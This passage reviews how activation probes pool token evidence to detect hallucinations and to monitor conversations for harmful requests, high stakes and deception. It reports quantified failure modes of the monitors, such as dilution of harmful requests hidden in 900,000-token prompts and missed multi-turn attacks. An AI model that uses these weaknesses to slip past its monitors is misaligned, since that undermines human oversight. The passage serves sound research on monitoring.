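| Token the probe reads | Mistral-7B, trivia | Mistral-7B, maths | Llama-3-8B, trivia | Llama-3-8B, maths |
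|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Second to last | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Last | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| End of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The exact answer is the best position in every column, but its lead over the last token ranges from 0.02 to 0.18.

The probe in the first row uses the activation at the end of the question, when the model has not yet written anything and there is no error to detect. It can still predict fairly well whether the answer will be wrong, presumably because the activation contains information about how well the model can handle the question. A detector may therefore score well on whole answers without ever finding the wrong word.

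*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) reports the same trends whether its probes read the last token, the end of the exact answer or the token just before it, though the three positions may still differ in how well they detect errors.

Reading every token avoids having to choose among them. *What are Models Thinking about?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to select tokens. One applies the standard multiple-instance assumption directly to classifications of individual tokens, but this requires a token classifier, which answer-level labels do not directly provide.

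### How HaMI learns from whole answers

Niu and colleagues built HaMI, short for "hallucination detection as multiple instance learning", to learn the token classifier and the selection of tokens together. A small network with two layers reads one activation at a time and gives each token a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1. The score of an answer with $n$ tokens is the mean of its $k$ highest token scores, where

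$$k = \lfloor 0.1\,n \rfloor + 1$$

This gives one token for a five-token answer, two for a ten-token answer and 75 for a 740-token answer.

Let $S^+$ be the score of a wrong answer and $S^-$ the score of a right one. The main part of the training loss is

$$L = 1 - S^+ + S^-$$

If the two highest scores in a ten-token wrong answer are 0.9 and 0.7, then $S^+ = 0.8$. If the two highest in a right answer of the same length are 0.3 and 0.1, then $S^- = 0.2$ and the loss is 0.4. Training raises the selected scores in the wrong answer and lowers those in the right one. The tokens selected in the right answer are the harmless ones with the highest scores, so training focuses on the cases most likely to cause false alarms.

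The loss that Niu and colleagues use is the sum of $1 - S^+$ and $S^-$, so it pulls the score of every wrong answer towards 1 and the score of every right answer towards 0, however the answers are paired. They describe the detector as a ranking model, but the loss doesn't directly compare the two answers in a pair.

A second term penalizes differences between neighbouring tokens:

$$(s_i - s_{i-1})^2$$

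Suppose one token scores 1 and all the others score 0. Each of the two jumps adds 1 to the penalty, for a total of 2. If the scores instead rise and fall through 0.5 on either side, the four steps add 0.25 each, for a total of 1. The penalty therefore favours a gradual rise and fall over a spike at one token. This suits activations, because an error can leave traces in those of later tokens, but it also blurs the error's position. Niu and colleagues show an example in which the highest scores fall on or near the words that answer the question, but one example doesn't show how well HaMI locates errors in general.

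On their data, results were stable for any share of tokens between 0 and 20%, where a share of 0 leaves only the highest-scoring token. Most of the answers have fewer than 20 tokens, so these settings often differ by only one or two tokens.

### Agreement among repeated answers

HaMI's full version also uses evidence from outside the answer. The model answers the same question several times, and another language model groups the answers by meaning. If $P$ is the share of answers that agree with the one under examination, HaMI replaces each activation $x_i$ with

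$$x_i' = (1 + \lambda P)\,x_i$$

with $\lambda = 1$. If five of six answers name Sydney, the scaling multiplies every activation in the answer about Sydney by 1.83. If only one does, the factor is 1.17. The idea is that models tend to repeat what they know and vary what they make up. A model that is consistently wrong about Australia defeats this check.

Because every token in an answer gets the same factor, the scaling adds information about the bag as a whole but not about which token is wrong.

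Niu and colleagues tested HaMI on three models and four sets of questions: TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD (based on Wikipedia), Natural Questions (Google searches) and BioASQ (biomedicine). The strongest rival that used activations was SAPLMA, a four-layer network that reads only the last token. These are AUROC scores averaged over the four sets:

| Model | SAPLMA, last token | HaMI without scaling | HaMI with scaling |
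|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.802 | 0.812 | 0.845 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.838 | 0.853 | 0.874 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.770 | 0.814 | 0.834 |

On the two smaller models, the scaling raised the average more than the switch from the last token to learned selection did, but on the largest model the switch raised it more. With only about 400 answers in each test set, small differences on any one set could easily be due to chance.

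Niu and colleagues' comparison of token positions needs care for the same reason. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, the first token scored 0.849, the second to last 0.878, the last 0.890 and HaMI 0.897. That HaMI score is with scaling, and without it HaMI scored 0.854. They do not state whether they also scaled the activations at the fixed positions, but they probably did, because SAPLMA's last-token score on the original activations was only 0.835. If so, learned selection added just 0.007; otherwise, the last token alone beat unscaled HaMI by 0.036. Either way, this result gives little evidence that HaMI's accuracy comes from selecting tokens.

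### When scaling widens the margin

Fujikawa and Sato asked why multiplying the activations helps. They define an answer's margin as its score before the final squashing function, with the sign reversed for right answers, so a larger margin means a more confident correct verdict. For a detector whose weights stay fixed, they show that scaling by $1 + p$ changes the answer's score $S$ to

$$\tilde{S} = S - p\,C$$

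where $C$ measures how quickly the score falls as the activations grow. In trained detectors, $C$ was positive on average for both kinds of answer. Scaling therefore lowers the scores of right answers, which widens their margins, but it also lowers the scores of wrong answers, which narrows theirs.

The two effects differ in size. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, the average agreement was 0.93 for right answers and 0.45 for wrong ones, and $C$ was also larger for right answers. The scores of right answers consequently fell about 2.5 times as far. Let $\gamma$ be this ratio. The average margin over all answers grows if

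$$\frac{\text{number of right answers}}{\text{number of wrong answers}} > \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

The condition held for every model and question set checked. SQuAD with Llama-3.1-8B came closest to failing, with 0.52 right answers for every wrong one, above the threshold of 0.39.

But a wider average margin does not imply better detection. If scaling lowered every score by the same amount, $\gamma$ would be 1 and the average margin would grow whenever right answers outnumbered wrong ones. The answers would stay in the same order, so the AUROC would not change. Fujikawa and Sato acknowledge that their theorem does not cover ranking. The useful part of their account is that scores fall further for right answers, and the measured agreement of 0.93 against 0.45 already explains much of that. Agreement is a good predictor of correctness by itself, and scaling is a way to give the probe that information.

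### The maximum of each feature

Fujikawa and Sato propose a detector that needs only one answer. It adapts a network that Yoon Kim designed in 2014 to classify sentences. A layer first converts each activation into 256 features, none of which can be negative. The network then keeps the highest value of each feature anywhere in the answer and adds up these values with learned weights:

$$u_i = \max(0,\, W^\top x_i), \qquad v_j = \max_i u_{ij}, \qquad S = w^\top v$$

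Here $u_{ij}$ is feature $j$ at token $i$. One feature may peak at a name and another at a date, so the final score can combine evidence from different tokens. HaMI scores each token separately and can only average those scores. The drawback, shared with other entry-by-entry maxima, is that adding a token can lower the final score.

When Fujikawa and Sato took the maximum of the raw activations and then applied the network, instead of applying the network first, AUROC fell by between 0.007 and 0.057. The largest drop was on TriviaQA with Llama-3.3-70B, from 0.937 to 0.880, which is below the 0.913 they got by averaging the raw activations. A pattern that identifies an error may involve many entries of one activation. Taking the maximum of each entry first mixes entries from different tokens, so the network's input no longer shows which entries occurred together. With mean pooling, changing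 the order changed the scores by at most 0.002.

They prefer the maximum to the mean because of its effect on training. Suppose a feature responds to only one token in ten. The mean divides the feature's signal by the length of the answer, so the gradient that reaches its weights is at most about a tenth as large as with the maximum. They measure the squared norm of the whole gradient, which makes the difference a factor of a hundred. In trained networks, most features responded to far more than a tenth of the tokens, and the median ratio of squared gradients was about 3 to 6 on short answers and 15 to 18 on long ones.

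This shows that averaging weakens the training signal, but averaging may still learn an equally good rule. Fujikawa and Sato trained with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts each weight's step to the size of its recent gradients, which should cancel much of a uniform difference in gradient size. The ratio was also highest, about 17, for long answers from the 70B model, where the maximum had no advantage.

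### Short answers and long answers

Fujikawa and Sato reran HaMI and several last-token probes on the same answers and labels. For short answers, they used the same four sets of questions, with between about 2,600 and 5,400 test answers for each model and set. For long answers, they used LongFact++, a collection of prompts from Obeso and colleagues on specialised topics, well-known people, landmark court cases and research literature. Obeso and colleagues asked the models for as many names, numbers and dates as possible, which gives the models many chances to invent something. These answers are about 740 tokens long, compared with averages of 6 to 35 for the short answers.

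The table gives AUROC scores. The short-answer scores are averages over the four sets, and the 8B model's long answers come from its chat version.

| Detector | Short, 8B | Short, 12B | Short, 70B | Long, 8B | Long, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, linear probe | 0.824 | 0.849 | 0.889 | 0.623 | 0.633 |
| Last token, SAPLMA | 0.818 | 0.864 | 0.890 | 0.647 | 0.637 |
| HaMI without scaling | 0.825 | 0.870 | 0.876 | 0.711 | 0.665 |
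| HaMI with scaling | 0.877 | 0.889 | 0.885 | 0.711 | 0.663 |
| Mean of each feature | 0.847 | 0.882 | 0.879 | 0.759 | 0.739 |
| Maximum of each feature | 0.866 | 0.897 | 0.900 | 0.783 | 0.739 |

On short answers, HaMI without scaling roughly ties with the two last-token probes. It is slightly ahead of the better probe on the two smaller models and behind both on the largest. The 0.044 lead over SAPLMA that Niu and colleagues found on the 70B model disappears in the rerun, mainly because SAPLMA does much better. Selecting tokens may make little difference on answers this short. The median TriviaQA answer from Llama-3.1-8B has five tokens, so its last token comes at most four tokens after any error.

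Taking the maximum of each feature does better than unscaled HaMI in all twelve combinations of model and question set, and the difference is significant in eleven. Compared with scaled HaMI, the difference is significant in only four combinations, and the maximum does better in three of them. The network that uses the maximum therefore does about as well with one answer as scaled HaMI does with five.

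HaMI with scaling keeps one advantage, a smaller drop in performance on unfamiliar questions. When Fujikawa and Sato trained on three datasets and tested on the fourth, its AUROC fell by 0.019 on average, compared with 0.036 for the maximum and 0.046 for HaMI without scaling. Scaling uses the agreement among repeated answers to each new question, which does not depend on the training data.

Measuring that agreement is slow. On short questions, Llama-3.1-8B took 0.40 seconds to write one answer and 13.73 seconds to write it with four more and compare them. The 70B model took 6.12 and 42.04 seconds. Much of the extra time on the smaller models went on calls to another language model to compare meanings, so a faster comparison would narrow the gap. Taking the maximum of each feature needs no such calls, and a program can update it while the model writes, which adds about 0.5% to the total time.

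On long answers, the last token predicts hallucination poorly, and every detector that pools over tokens does better. On the 8B model, taking the maximum over tokens gives an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.647 for the best fixed-position probe. Answer length cannot explain this gap, since length alone gives at most 0.59. Possible causes of the drop from short to long answers include the training data, which had only 1,000 long answers but up to 4,000 short ones, and the different rule used to label long answers.

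Scaling makes no difference on long answers, probably because two 740-token answers almost never have the same meaning throughout. Each answer then matches only itself, so $P$ is 0.2 for nearly all of them and the scaling can't distinguish between them. Scaling still takes more than five times as long as generating a single answer.

HaMI also trails the plain mean here, perhaps because a fixed tenth of the tokens is too many. An entity in these answers typically has about five tokens. If two entities are wrong and the errors leave no traces elsewhere, 65 of the 75 tokens that HaMI selects show no sign of error, but training raises their scores anyway. Scoring tokens separately is probably not the cause, because Fujikawa and Sato also tried log-sum-exp pooling of token scores, and it gave the best result on both the 8B model (0.784) and the 70B model (0.752). The advantage on long answers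 therefore does not depend on combining features from different tokens.

### A threshold in the labels

Fujikawa and Sato use a threshold rule instead of the "any error" rule. They count a long answer as hallucinated only if at least 10% of its checked entities are unsupported. The median answer has 13 or 14 checked entities, so it needs at least two unsupported ones to count as hallucinated.

Training and testing therefore both penalize a probe that correctly picks out the only invented name in such an answer. Detectors that follow the standard assumption most closely could be affected most.

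The rule may also help explain the tie between mean and maximum on the 70B model, since an average suits labels that depend on a share. On the 8B model the maximum still led by 0.024 (95% interval 0.014 to 0.034), so the rule does not always favour the mean. Fujikawa and Sato report no results for other thresholds. Relabelling the same answers under "any error" would show how much the ranking of the detectors depends on the rule.

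A practical reason to use some threshold is that the automatic checker raises false alarms. If it raised them independently at the rate Obeso and colleagues measured on altered Wikipedia passages, more than half of all error-free answers of this size would still cross the 10% threshold. But only 45% of the 70B model's test answers crossed it, including those with real errors. The checker must therefore raise false alarms less often on these answers than on the passages, or its false alarms must be concentrated in a few answers. One difference between the studies is that Fujikawa and Sato count only entities marked "not supported", while Obeso and colleagues also count those with insufficient information.

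### Labels on entities

Obeso and colleagues use the entity labels directly. Their probe gives each token a probability of belonging to an invented entity. Even so, multiple-instance learning has a part in its training, because an entity is itself a small bag. The median span has five tokens and a tenth of them have 13 or more, and often only some of the tokens are wrong. The loss combines two terms:

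$$L = (1 - \omega)\,L_{\text{token}} + \omega\,L_{\text{span}}$$

The first loss term copies each entity's label to all its tokens and treats tokens outside entities as negative. The second compares the label with the highest token score in the span, as the standard assumption requires. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the probe starts with the stable signal from the copied labels and moves to the maximum once its scores are good enough to pick out a sensible token.

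On long answers, the linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.854 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.867 for Llama-3.3-70B. At a threshold that flags 10% of supported entities, they caught 59% and 65% of invented ones. Adjusting the language model during training as well raised the AUROC to 0.894 and 0.905, but the result is no longer a probe on a fixed model.

The 0.854 is the chance that an invented entity scores above a supported one, while the 0.783 of the best network in the table for long answers from the 8B model is the chance that an answer with more than 10% of its entities unsupported scores above an answer with fewer. The gap of 0.07 therefore doesn't measure the loss from using labels on whole answers. Classifying answers is harder than classifying entities in one respect, because answers with 9% and 11% of their entities unsupported are nearly alike but belong to different classes. However, a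 detector of faulty answers can also use the difficulty of the question, which is little help in choosing between two entities in the same answer.

Only one of their tests scores whole answers. It uses mathematics problems, which have no entities to check and which the probes had never trained on. They took the highest token score in each solution and reached 0.845 and 0.864. Token scores learned from labelled entities can therefore also work at the bag level, at least on this kind of text.

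Easily obtained labels on short answers do not replace labels on long ones. When Obeso and colleagues trained probes only on TriviaQA, where each answer has a single entity to check, the probes stayed about 0.10 behind on long text regardless of the number of training examples. Probes trained on long text were less than 0.05 behind on short answers. A possible reason is that short answers contain little besides the words that determine whether they are right, so a probe trained on them is trained on little harmless text.

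Entity labels can miss errors, because many errors are false relations between real things. Obeso and colleagues give the example of a claim that someone joined the National Academy of Sciences in 1946. The academy and the year both exist, but the claim may still be false. Their checker sometimes handles this by marking a whole phrase. A reviewer who labels the complete answer avoids this problem, because "contains an error" covers false relations as well as invented names.

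LongFact++ would allow a direct test of how much a probe loses by training on answer-level labels. One probe could train on the entity labels and another, with the same design, only on answer labels derived from them. Comparing their scores on whole answers would measure the loss of accuracy, and comparing them on single entities would measure the loss of localization. Neither group ran this comparison, and Fujikawa and Sato leave locating errors to future work.

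A fair version should also compare the two at equal labelling effort. A reviewer who applies the "any error" rule can stop at the first error but has to check every entity in an error-free answer, so answer labels save effort only on faulty answers. The 10% rule saves less, because in a 13-entity answer the reviewer must find two errors before stopping.

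## Pooling in probes that monitor conversations

A monitor on a chat service has to judge whole conversations, and its training labels usually apply to whole conversations too, marking each one as high-stakes or not, harmful or not, or deceptive or not. This is a multiple-instance problem with the conversation as the bag. The bags can be extremely sparse. If a 900,000-token prompt contains a twenty-token request for help with a cyberattack, and the request leaves no traces in later activations, the witness rate is about 0.002%.

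One harmful request makes a conversation harmful, which fits the standard assumption. High stakes often come from the whole situation, which takes many words to establish. Whether a reply is deceptive can depend on something other than its words. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, train a deception probe on pairs of identical replies preceded by different instructions, one telling the model to be honest and the other to be deceptive. They leave the instruction out of the bag because a probe could otherwise identify the label from the word "deceptive". In one of their examples, this leaves 7 of 56 tokens. The reply's activations still depend on the instruction, so the probe may detect a trace of that word rather than an intention to deceive.

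### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues call a conversation high-stakes if the model's actions or answers could have serious real-world consequences, as with medical advice. For training data, they had GPT-4o invent pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and then write messages that might arise in each. GPT-4o also rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, and the researchers dropped messages with ratings of 4 to 7 or low confidence. They used a classifier that only counted words to help remove messages in which a word such as "trivial" revealed the label. About 8,000 messages remained, each roughly 20 to 200 words long. The test data came from six other datasets, including medical notes and real chatbot conversations, which GPT-4o also labeled.

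They compared six pooling rules: the last token, the mean, the maximum, attention, a softmax average that weights each token by its own score, and the maximum of rolling means. The last of these averages the scores in every run of $T = 40$ neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average:

$$S = \max_i \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} s_{i+t}$$

Attention, softmax and the mean did best and differed little from one another. The two rules based on a maximum came close to them on only one dataset, MTS Dialog, which has 86 test conversations. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the label often depends on every token, and that only the three best rules use all of them.

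Two of the rules can act much like a plain mean, which makes the ranking less surprising. The softmax probe divides scores by 5 before computing the weights, so a token that scores 4 gets only 3.3 times the weight of one that scores −2, compared with about 400 times without the division. Unless training makes the scores very large, the result is close to a plain mean. The rolling window is also close to a mean on the shortest training messages, because its 40 tokens cover most or all of a 20-word message. Training therefore did little to fit the probe for finding a short passage in a long text.

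The attention probe had an average AUROC of 0.916 on the test collections. At a threshold that flags 1% of low-stakes conversations, it caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, while the best language model used as a monitor caught 55%. Hand-written examples show both false positives and false negatives. The probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an "emergency exit", but stopped flagging it when the researchers removed "emergency". It could also give a low score to a message that asked for a Barcelona itinerary and then for instructions on harassing people. In a third example, the word "jammer" had the highest score, but the probe missed the conversation because the attention weights were higher on "research" and "purposes".

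### How length affects each rule

These conversations are short, about 300 tokens on average by one later estimate, so they don't test the rules on sparse bags. In a simple model of sparse bags, the scores of harmless tokens are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a harmful passage raises the scores of its tokens by $\Delta$. The threshold for each rule and length is set to flag 1% of harmless texts. The table gives the approximate $\Delta$ at which each rule catches half of the harmful texts.

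| Rule | 1 harmful token in 10,000 | 10 neighbouring tokens in 10,000 | All 10,000 tokens | 10 neighbouring tokens in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 233 | 23 | 0.02 | 233 |
| Maximum | 4.8 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Highest mean of 10 neighbouring tokens | 12 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

Averaging over a window works best when the window is about as long as the harmful passage, because this cancels much of the noise without including harmless tokens. Taking the mean over the whole conversation is best only when the evidence is spread throughout it, and taking the maximum is best only when the evidence is a single token.

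Monitors often use one threshold for texts of all lengths. If a threshold on the maximum flags 1% of harmless texts with 10,000 tokens, it flags 63% of harmless texts with a million, by the same calculation as for false alarms in long bags. The windowed rule has the same problem, but it separates a ten-token passage from the noise more clearly, so its threshold can be higher. With the mean, misses increase with length but false alarms don't.

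### The Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran into both problems when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes on 3,175 short prompts, 1,969 of them harmful. To make long test prompts, they combined short requests with entire code repositories, placing a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

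Softmax attention might seem safe from dilution, since its weights depend on what each token contains. But the weights have to add up to 1, and every harmless token takes a little. Suppose that each token of a twenty-token request has $e^5 \approx 148$ times the weight of a harmless token. With $n$ harmless tokens, the share of the weight on the request is

$$\frac{20e^5}{20e^5 + n}$$

The request gets 75% of the weight for $n = 1{,}000$ and 0.3% for $n = 900{,}000$. To keep half of the weight on the request in the longer prompt, the probe would have to give each request token 45,000 times the weight of any other token, instead of 148 times. Training on short prompts does not push the probe toward such an extreme ratio.

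The first replacement, MultiMax, uses a hard maximum. A small network turns each activation into a vector $y_j$, several "heads" score it with learned vectors $v_h$, and the probe adds up each head's highest score:

$$S = \sum_{h} \max_j \; v_h \cdot y_j$$

Like a plain maximum, the sum of each head's maximum score can't fall as the text gets longer, and a longer text gives each head more tokens on which it could score high. The heads may reach their maximums at different tokens, so the text can score higher than any single token's total. If one token's two head scores are 3 and −5 and another's are −5 and 3, each token's total is −2, but the text scores 6.

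The second replacement, the windowed version, has ten heads and computes an attention-weighted average within each run of ten tokens, then takes the maximum over the runs. A relevant token competes for weight with only nine neighbours, however long the prompt is. These are the error rates on ordinary coding prompts and on harmful ones:

| Classifier | Short: false alarms | Short: misses | Long: false alarms | Long: misses |
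|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, linear probe | 1.1% | 13.7% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Softmax attention | 0.3% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Hard maximum, 10 heads | 0.3% | 15.3% | 7.8% | 0.4% |
| Hard maximum, 20 heads | 1.1% | 9.5% | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Windowed attention | 0.7% | 8.6% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Softmax attention, trained on long prompts too | 0.6% | 9.4% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 0.3% | 8.6% | 0.7% | 6.1% |

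Kramár and colleagues write that softmax attention flags too much on long inputs, but in their results it raised no false alarms and missed 88% of the inputs it should have flagged. The hard maximum raised too many false alarms, and going from ten heads to twenty made this much worse. That fits the explanation that heads peak at different tokens, although results for the hard maximum also varied widely with the random starting point of training.

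Even the ten-head version raises fewer false alarms than it would if its errors were independent. If the short prompts had as many as 10,000 tokens, independent errors would raise the false alarm rate from 0.3% to about 24% at 900,000 tokens, and shorter prompts would imply an even higher rate. The measured rate is 7.8%, which suggests that false alarms cluster in certain texts.

At the measured rates, if 100 of a million long prompts were harmful, the hard maximum would miss at most one of the 100 and wrongly flag about 77,600 harmless prompts. The windowed probe would miss three and wrongly flag about 12,300. Softmax attention would miss 88. It flagged none of the 812 harmless test prompts, but with a sample of that size, its true false-positive rate could still be 0.4%, which would mean about 4,000 false alarms per million prompts.

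The researchers chose each threshold on short prompts, giving a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a miss. The error rates on long prompts could therefore have two causes. Dilution may have removed the difference between the scores of harmful and harmless prompts, or it may have lowered both sets of scores while keeping their order. In the second case, a lower threshold for long prompts would catch many of the harmful prompts that were missed. Error rates at a single threshold can't distinguish these causes, but an AUROC computed only on long prompts would help.

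Training on long prompts nearly eliminates the problem, so softmax attention can represent a rule that works at this length, but that training was 22 times as expensive. On public data sets where the training and test texts were of the same kind, attention did as well as any other rule, and the hard maximum and windowed versions were within 0.01 of its AUROC. The case for the window therefore applies to texts much longer than those used in training.

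A probe can also switch pooling rules after training, with mixed results. A probe trained with softmax attention and then switched to the hard maximum wrongly flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts. A probe trained with the window and then switched to the hard maximum had 1.9% false alarms and 1.7% misses. A plausible reason is that attention can give a harmless token a high score as long as its weight is small, and the hard maximum ignores the weights. Windowed training already penalizes such a token wherever its score dominates those of its neighbours.

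Conversations that become harmful over several turns are still hard to detect. The windowed probe missed 26% of them and softmax attention missed 36%. Another rule keeps a running average of the scores, halving the influence of earlier scores at every token, and takes the highest value the average reaches. It missed only 5%, but it also flagged 75% of the harmless conversations about security in the same format, so its low miss rate is of little use.

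### Agreement across a segment

Taking the maximum over windows still lets one short passage determine the score. This is a problem when harmless conversations contain alarming vocabulary, as discussions among biologists do. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring evidence from several windows. Its probes detect requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Each exchange has one label, but the probe must produce a score at every token while the model is writing.

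Their probe averages the token scores in every run of 16 tokens, giving a window score $\bar z_t$ at each position $t$. In training, the score of an exchange is the mean of its eight highest window scores. For harmless exchanges only, the loss has a second term, which measures how much the higher window scores differ from one another:

$$\frac{\sum_t p_t\,(\bar z_t - \mu)^2}{\sum_t p_t}, \qquad p_t = \sigma(\bar z_t / 2)$$

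Here $\mu$ is the average of the window scores, weighted by $p_t$. The penalty applies to a harmless exchange in which one technical term causes a spike, even if the other windows score low. Harmful exchanges are exempt because their evidence may appear in separate places, such as a request and a later elaboration. Performance fell when the researchers also penalized harmful exchanges.

Requiring eight windows adds little protection against a single high-scoring token, because the windows overlap. Suppose one token scores 50 and all the others score −2. All 16 windows that contain this token average 1.25, so the mean of the top eight is also 1.25, the same as the single best window. A genuine passage of 16 tokens that each score 4, surrounded by tokens that score −2, gets 3.25 under the new rule instead of 4. Averaging within each window is what protects against a lone token, which must score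 above 30 to bring its window above 0. Requiring the eight windows not to overlap would match the stated aim better.

The method still improved on its closest baseline, SWiM, a probe by Hoagy Cunningham et al. that uses the same 16-token windows with softmax weights. On the biological data with Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC rose from 0.974 to 0.982, and He et al. report a 35.55% improvement in the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate.

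They mostly use a version of AUROC that covers only false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, with those rates on a logarithmic scale. Guessing scores about 0.02 and a perfect probe scores 1. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over seven sets of harmless text for the chemical tests and over McKenzie and colleagues' six collections for the high-stakes tests.

| Pooling | Chemical weapons | High-stakes |
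|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.557 | 0.671 |
| Softmax | 0.670 | 0.677 |
| Attention | 0.751 | 0.697 |
| Windowed attention, as in the Gemini probes | 0.702 | 0.628 |
| SWiM | 0.789 | 0.659 |
| Segment agreement | 0.817 | 0.665 |

On the chemical data, most of the gain over SWiM comes from using the top eight windows. The penalty adds 0.005 to 0.007, depending on the model. For Llama, this increase is well within the variation between training runs.

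The ranking changes on the high-stakes data, where attention does best and even the plain mean slightly beats segment agreement. He and colleagues write that their method trails the best alternative there by at most 0.014, but in their figures for the separate collections it is 0.032 behind attention. They give length as one cause, since the weapons exchanges average about 3,000 tokens and the high-stakes ones about 300. They also consider high stakes to be more loosely defined. Both explanations are consistent with the evidence being spread over the whole conversation, in which case a mean loses nothing by including every token.

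The choice of harmless text can matter more than the pooling rule. In one biological test, the harmless examples were ordinary chatbot conversations, so subject alone nearly separated them from the harmful ones. Windowed attention scored 0.934 and segment agreement 0.960. In another test, both the harmful and the harmless conversations were about biology, and the scores fell to 0.196 and 0.683. The comparison may somewhat understate the Gemini design's performance, because He and colleagues describe a version with one set of attention weights, while the original has ten heads. Their own probe still raises false alarms on long professional discussions, where technical vocabulary continues long enough for many windows to agree.

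### When learned attention loses to the mean

Attention pooling beat the mean by almost 0.2 in the chemical tests, but it consistently did worse than a linear probe on the mean in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026). Bakker and Louizos wanted probes that could move from one language model to another, so they replaced each activation with a list of its angles to the activations of 600 reference texts. They trained the probes on 600 prompts from each of two collections, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat, with labels from Llama Guard, a model that marks answers as safe or unsafe.

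Their proposed explanation is label imbalance. Unsafe answers are rare, so a probe can reach a low loss by getting the safe ones right. This should hurt attention more than the mean, because attention also has to learn where to look, and it can learn that only from the few unsafe answers. The gradient shows why the two tasks depend on each other. If $t_i$ is the number that determines token $i$'s attention weight $a_i$, then

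$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial t_i} = a_i\,(s_i - S)$$

At the start of training, every attention weight is about $1/n$ and every score $s_i$ is close to the pooled score $S$. The weights hardly change until the scores differ, and a single informative token has less effect in a longer answer.

Bakker and Louizos tested the explanation by giving the rare class more weight in the loss. This substantially improved the attention probe but gave the mean probe no overall gain. The attention probe still did worse than the mean probe, and stronger regularization didn't close the gap. On BeaverTails, the attention probe nearly matched the mean probe on short answers but did much worse on long ones. On Toxic-chat, the largest remaining gap was on medium-length answers, so length doesn't fully explain the pattern.

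Imbalance is therefore at most part of the explanation. Attention pooling scored close to mean pooling on ordinary activations with the same labels, and Bakker and Louizos conclude that the failure is specific to attention combined with their lists of angles. They leave open whether the small training set caused the failure. Experiments by McKenzie and colleagues give some reason to suspect that it did, because mean pooling did best when training data was scarce, and attention and softmax needed more data to reach their best scores.

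The choice of tokens in the bag also affects the comparison. When Bajwa and Poesio reused the high-stakes training data with Llama-3.1-8B, they found that 53% of a typical example's tokens were markers that the chat format adds to every message. They removed these markers from the bag because including them diluted the pooled signal. A plain mean gives the markers the same weight as other tokens, while attention can learn to ignore them, which may explain part of attention's advantage in other studies.

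After the markers were removed, Bajwa and Poesio compared last-token, mean and attention pooling in probes for deception, high stakes and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim). The best pooling rule depended on the behaviour and the data. The three training sets differ in size, from 306 pairs for deception to 1,500 examples per class for high stakes, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the behaviour from that of having more data.

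## Bags whose members are whole statements

The probes in the preceding sections score tokens, but an instance can also be a whole statement, with one vector per statement and one label per document. Bags of statements are less sparse. If one of a document's eight statements is false, the witness rate is 12.5%, compared with 1% or 2% in the earlier token examples. Statements are also easier to check. A reviewer can say that "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1923" is false without deciding whether the error is at "1923" or at the full stop.

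Researchers in text classification have long used bags whose members are whole statements. The labels come from a database in one of the two established cases and from review ratings in the other, so nobody has to label the documents by hand.

### Sentences that name the same pair

Relation extraction turns text into database entries, such as that Roger McNamee founded Elevation Partners. Labeling sentences by hand is expensive, so researchers start with pairs that a database already lists as related and collect every sentence that contains both names in a pair. Early systems assumed that all of these sentences state the relation, an approach called distant supervision. In this report's terms, this is single-instance learning, because every sentence gets its pair's label.

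Riedel, Yao and McCallum (2010), in *Modeling Relations and Their Mentions without Labeled Text*, measured how often that assumption fails. For three relations in Freebase, a large public database, they sampled 100 sentences each from the New York Times and from Wikipedia. These are the shares of sentences that named a related pair but did not state the relation:

| Relation | New York Times | Wikipedia |
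|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 38% | 20% |
| Place of birth | 35% | 20% |
| One place contains another | 20% | 10% |

The reported averages are 31% and 13%, although the figures in the Wikipedia column average 17%. Newspapers often mention a person and a country together because of an event, and few readers need to be told the person's nationality.

Riedel and colleagues replaced the old assumption with "expressed at least once": if two entities are related, at least one sentence that names both might express the relation. Apart from the cautious "might", this is the standard assumption, with all the sentences about one pair as the bag. Each sentence has a hidden label $z_i$, which is 1 if the sentence states the relation. Training rewards a set of hidden labels according to

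$$F(z) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the pair is related and } \sum_i z_i \geq 1 \\ -1 & \text{if the pair is related and } \sum_i z_i = 0 \\ -\sum_i z_i & \text{if the pair is unrelated} \end{cases}$$

The reward for a related pair is the same whether the model labels one sentence positive or five, so it doesn't encourage the model to label doubtful sentences positive. The learner makes a series of small changes to its guesses. It adjusts the weights whenever the model scores one guess higher than the next but the reward for that guess is lower.

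Two annotators checked the 1,000 most confident new facts that each system found in the New York Times. Precision, the share that were correct, was 91% with the new rule and 87% with distant supervision. A third system used the same hidden labels but rewarded every extra positive sentence. It did much worse than distant supervision, so the hidden labels alone don't explain the gain. The annotators judged facts about pairs, so these figures measure accuracy on bags, not whether the system found the right sentences.

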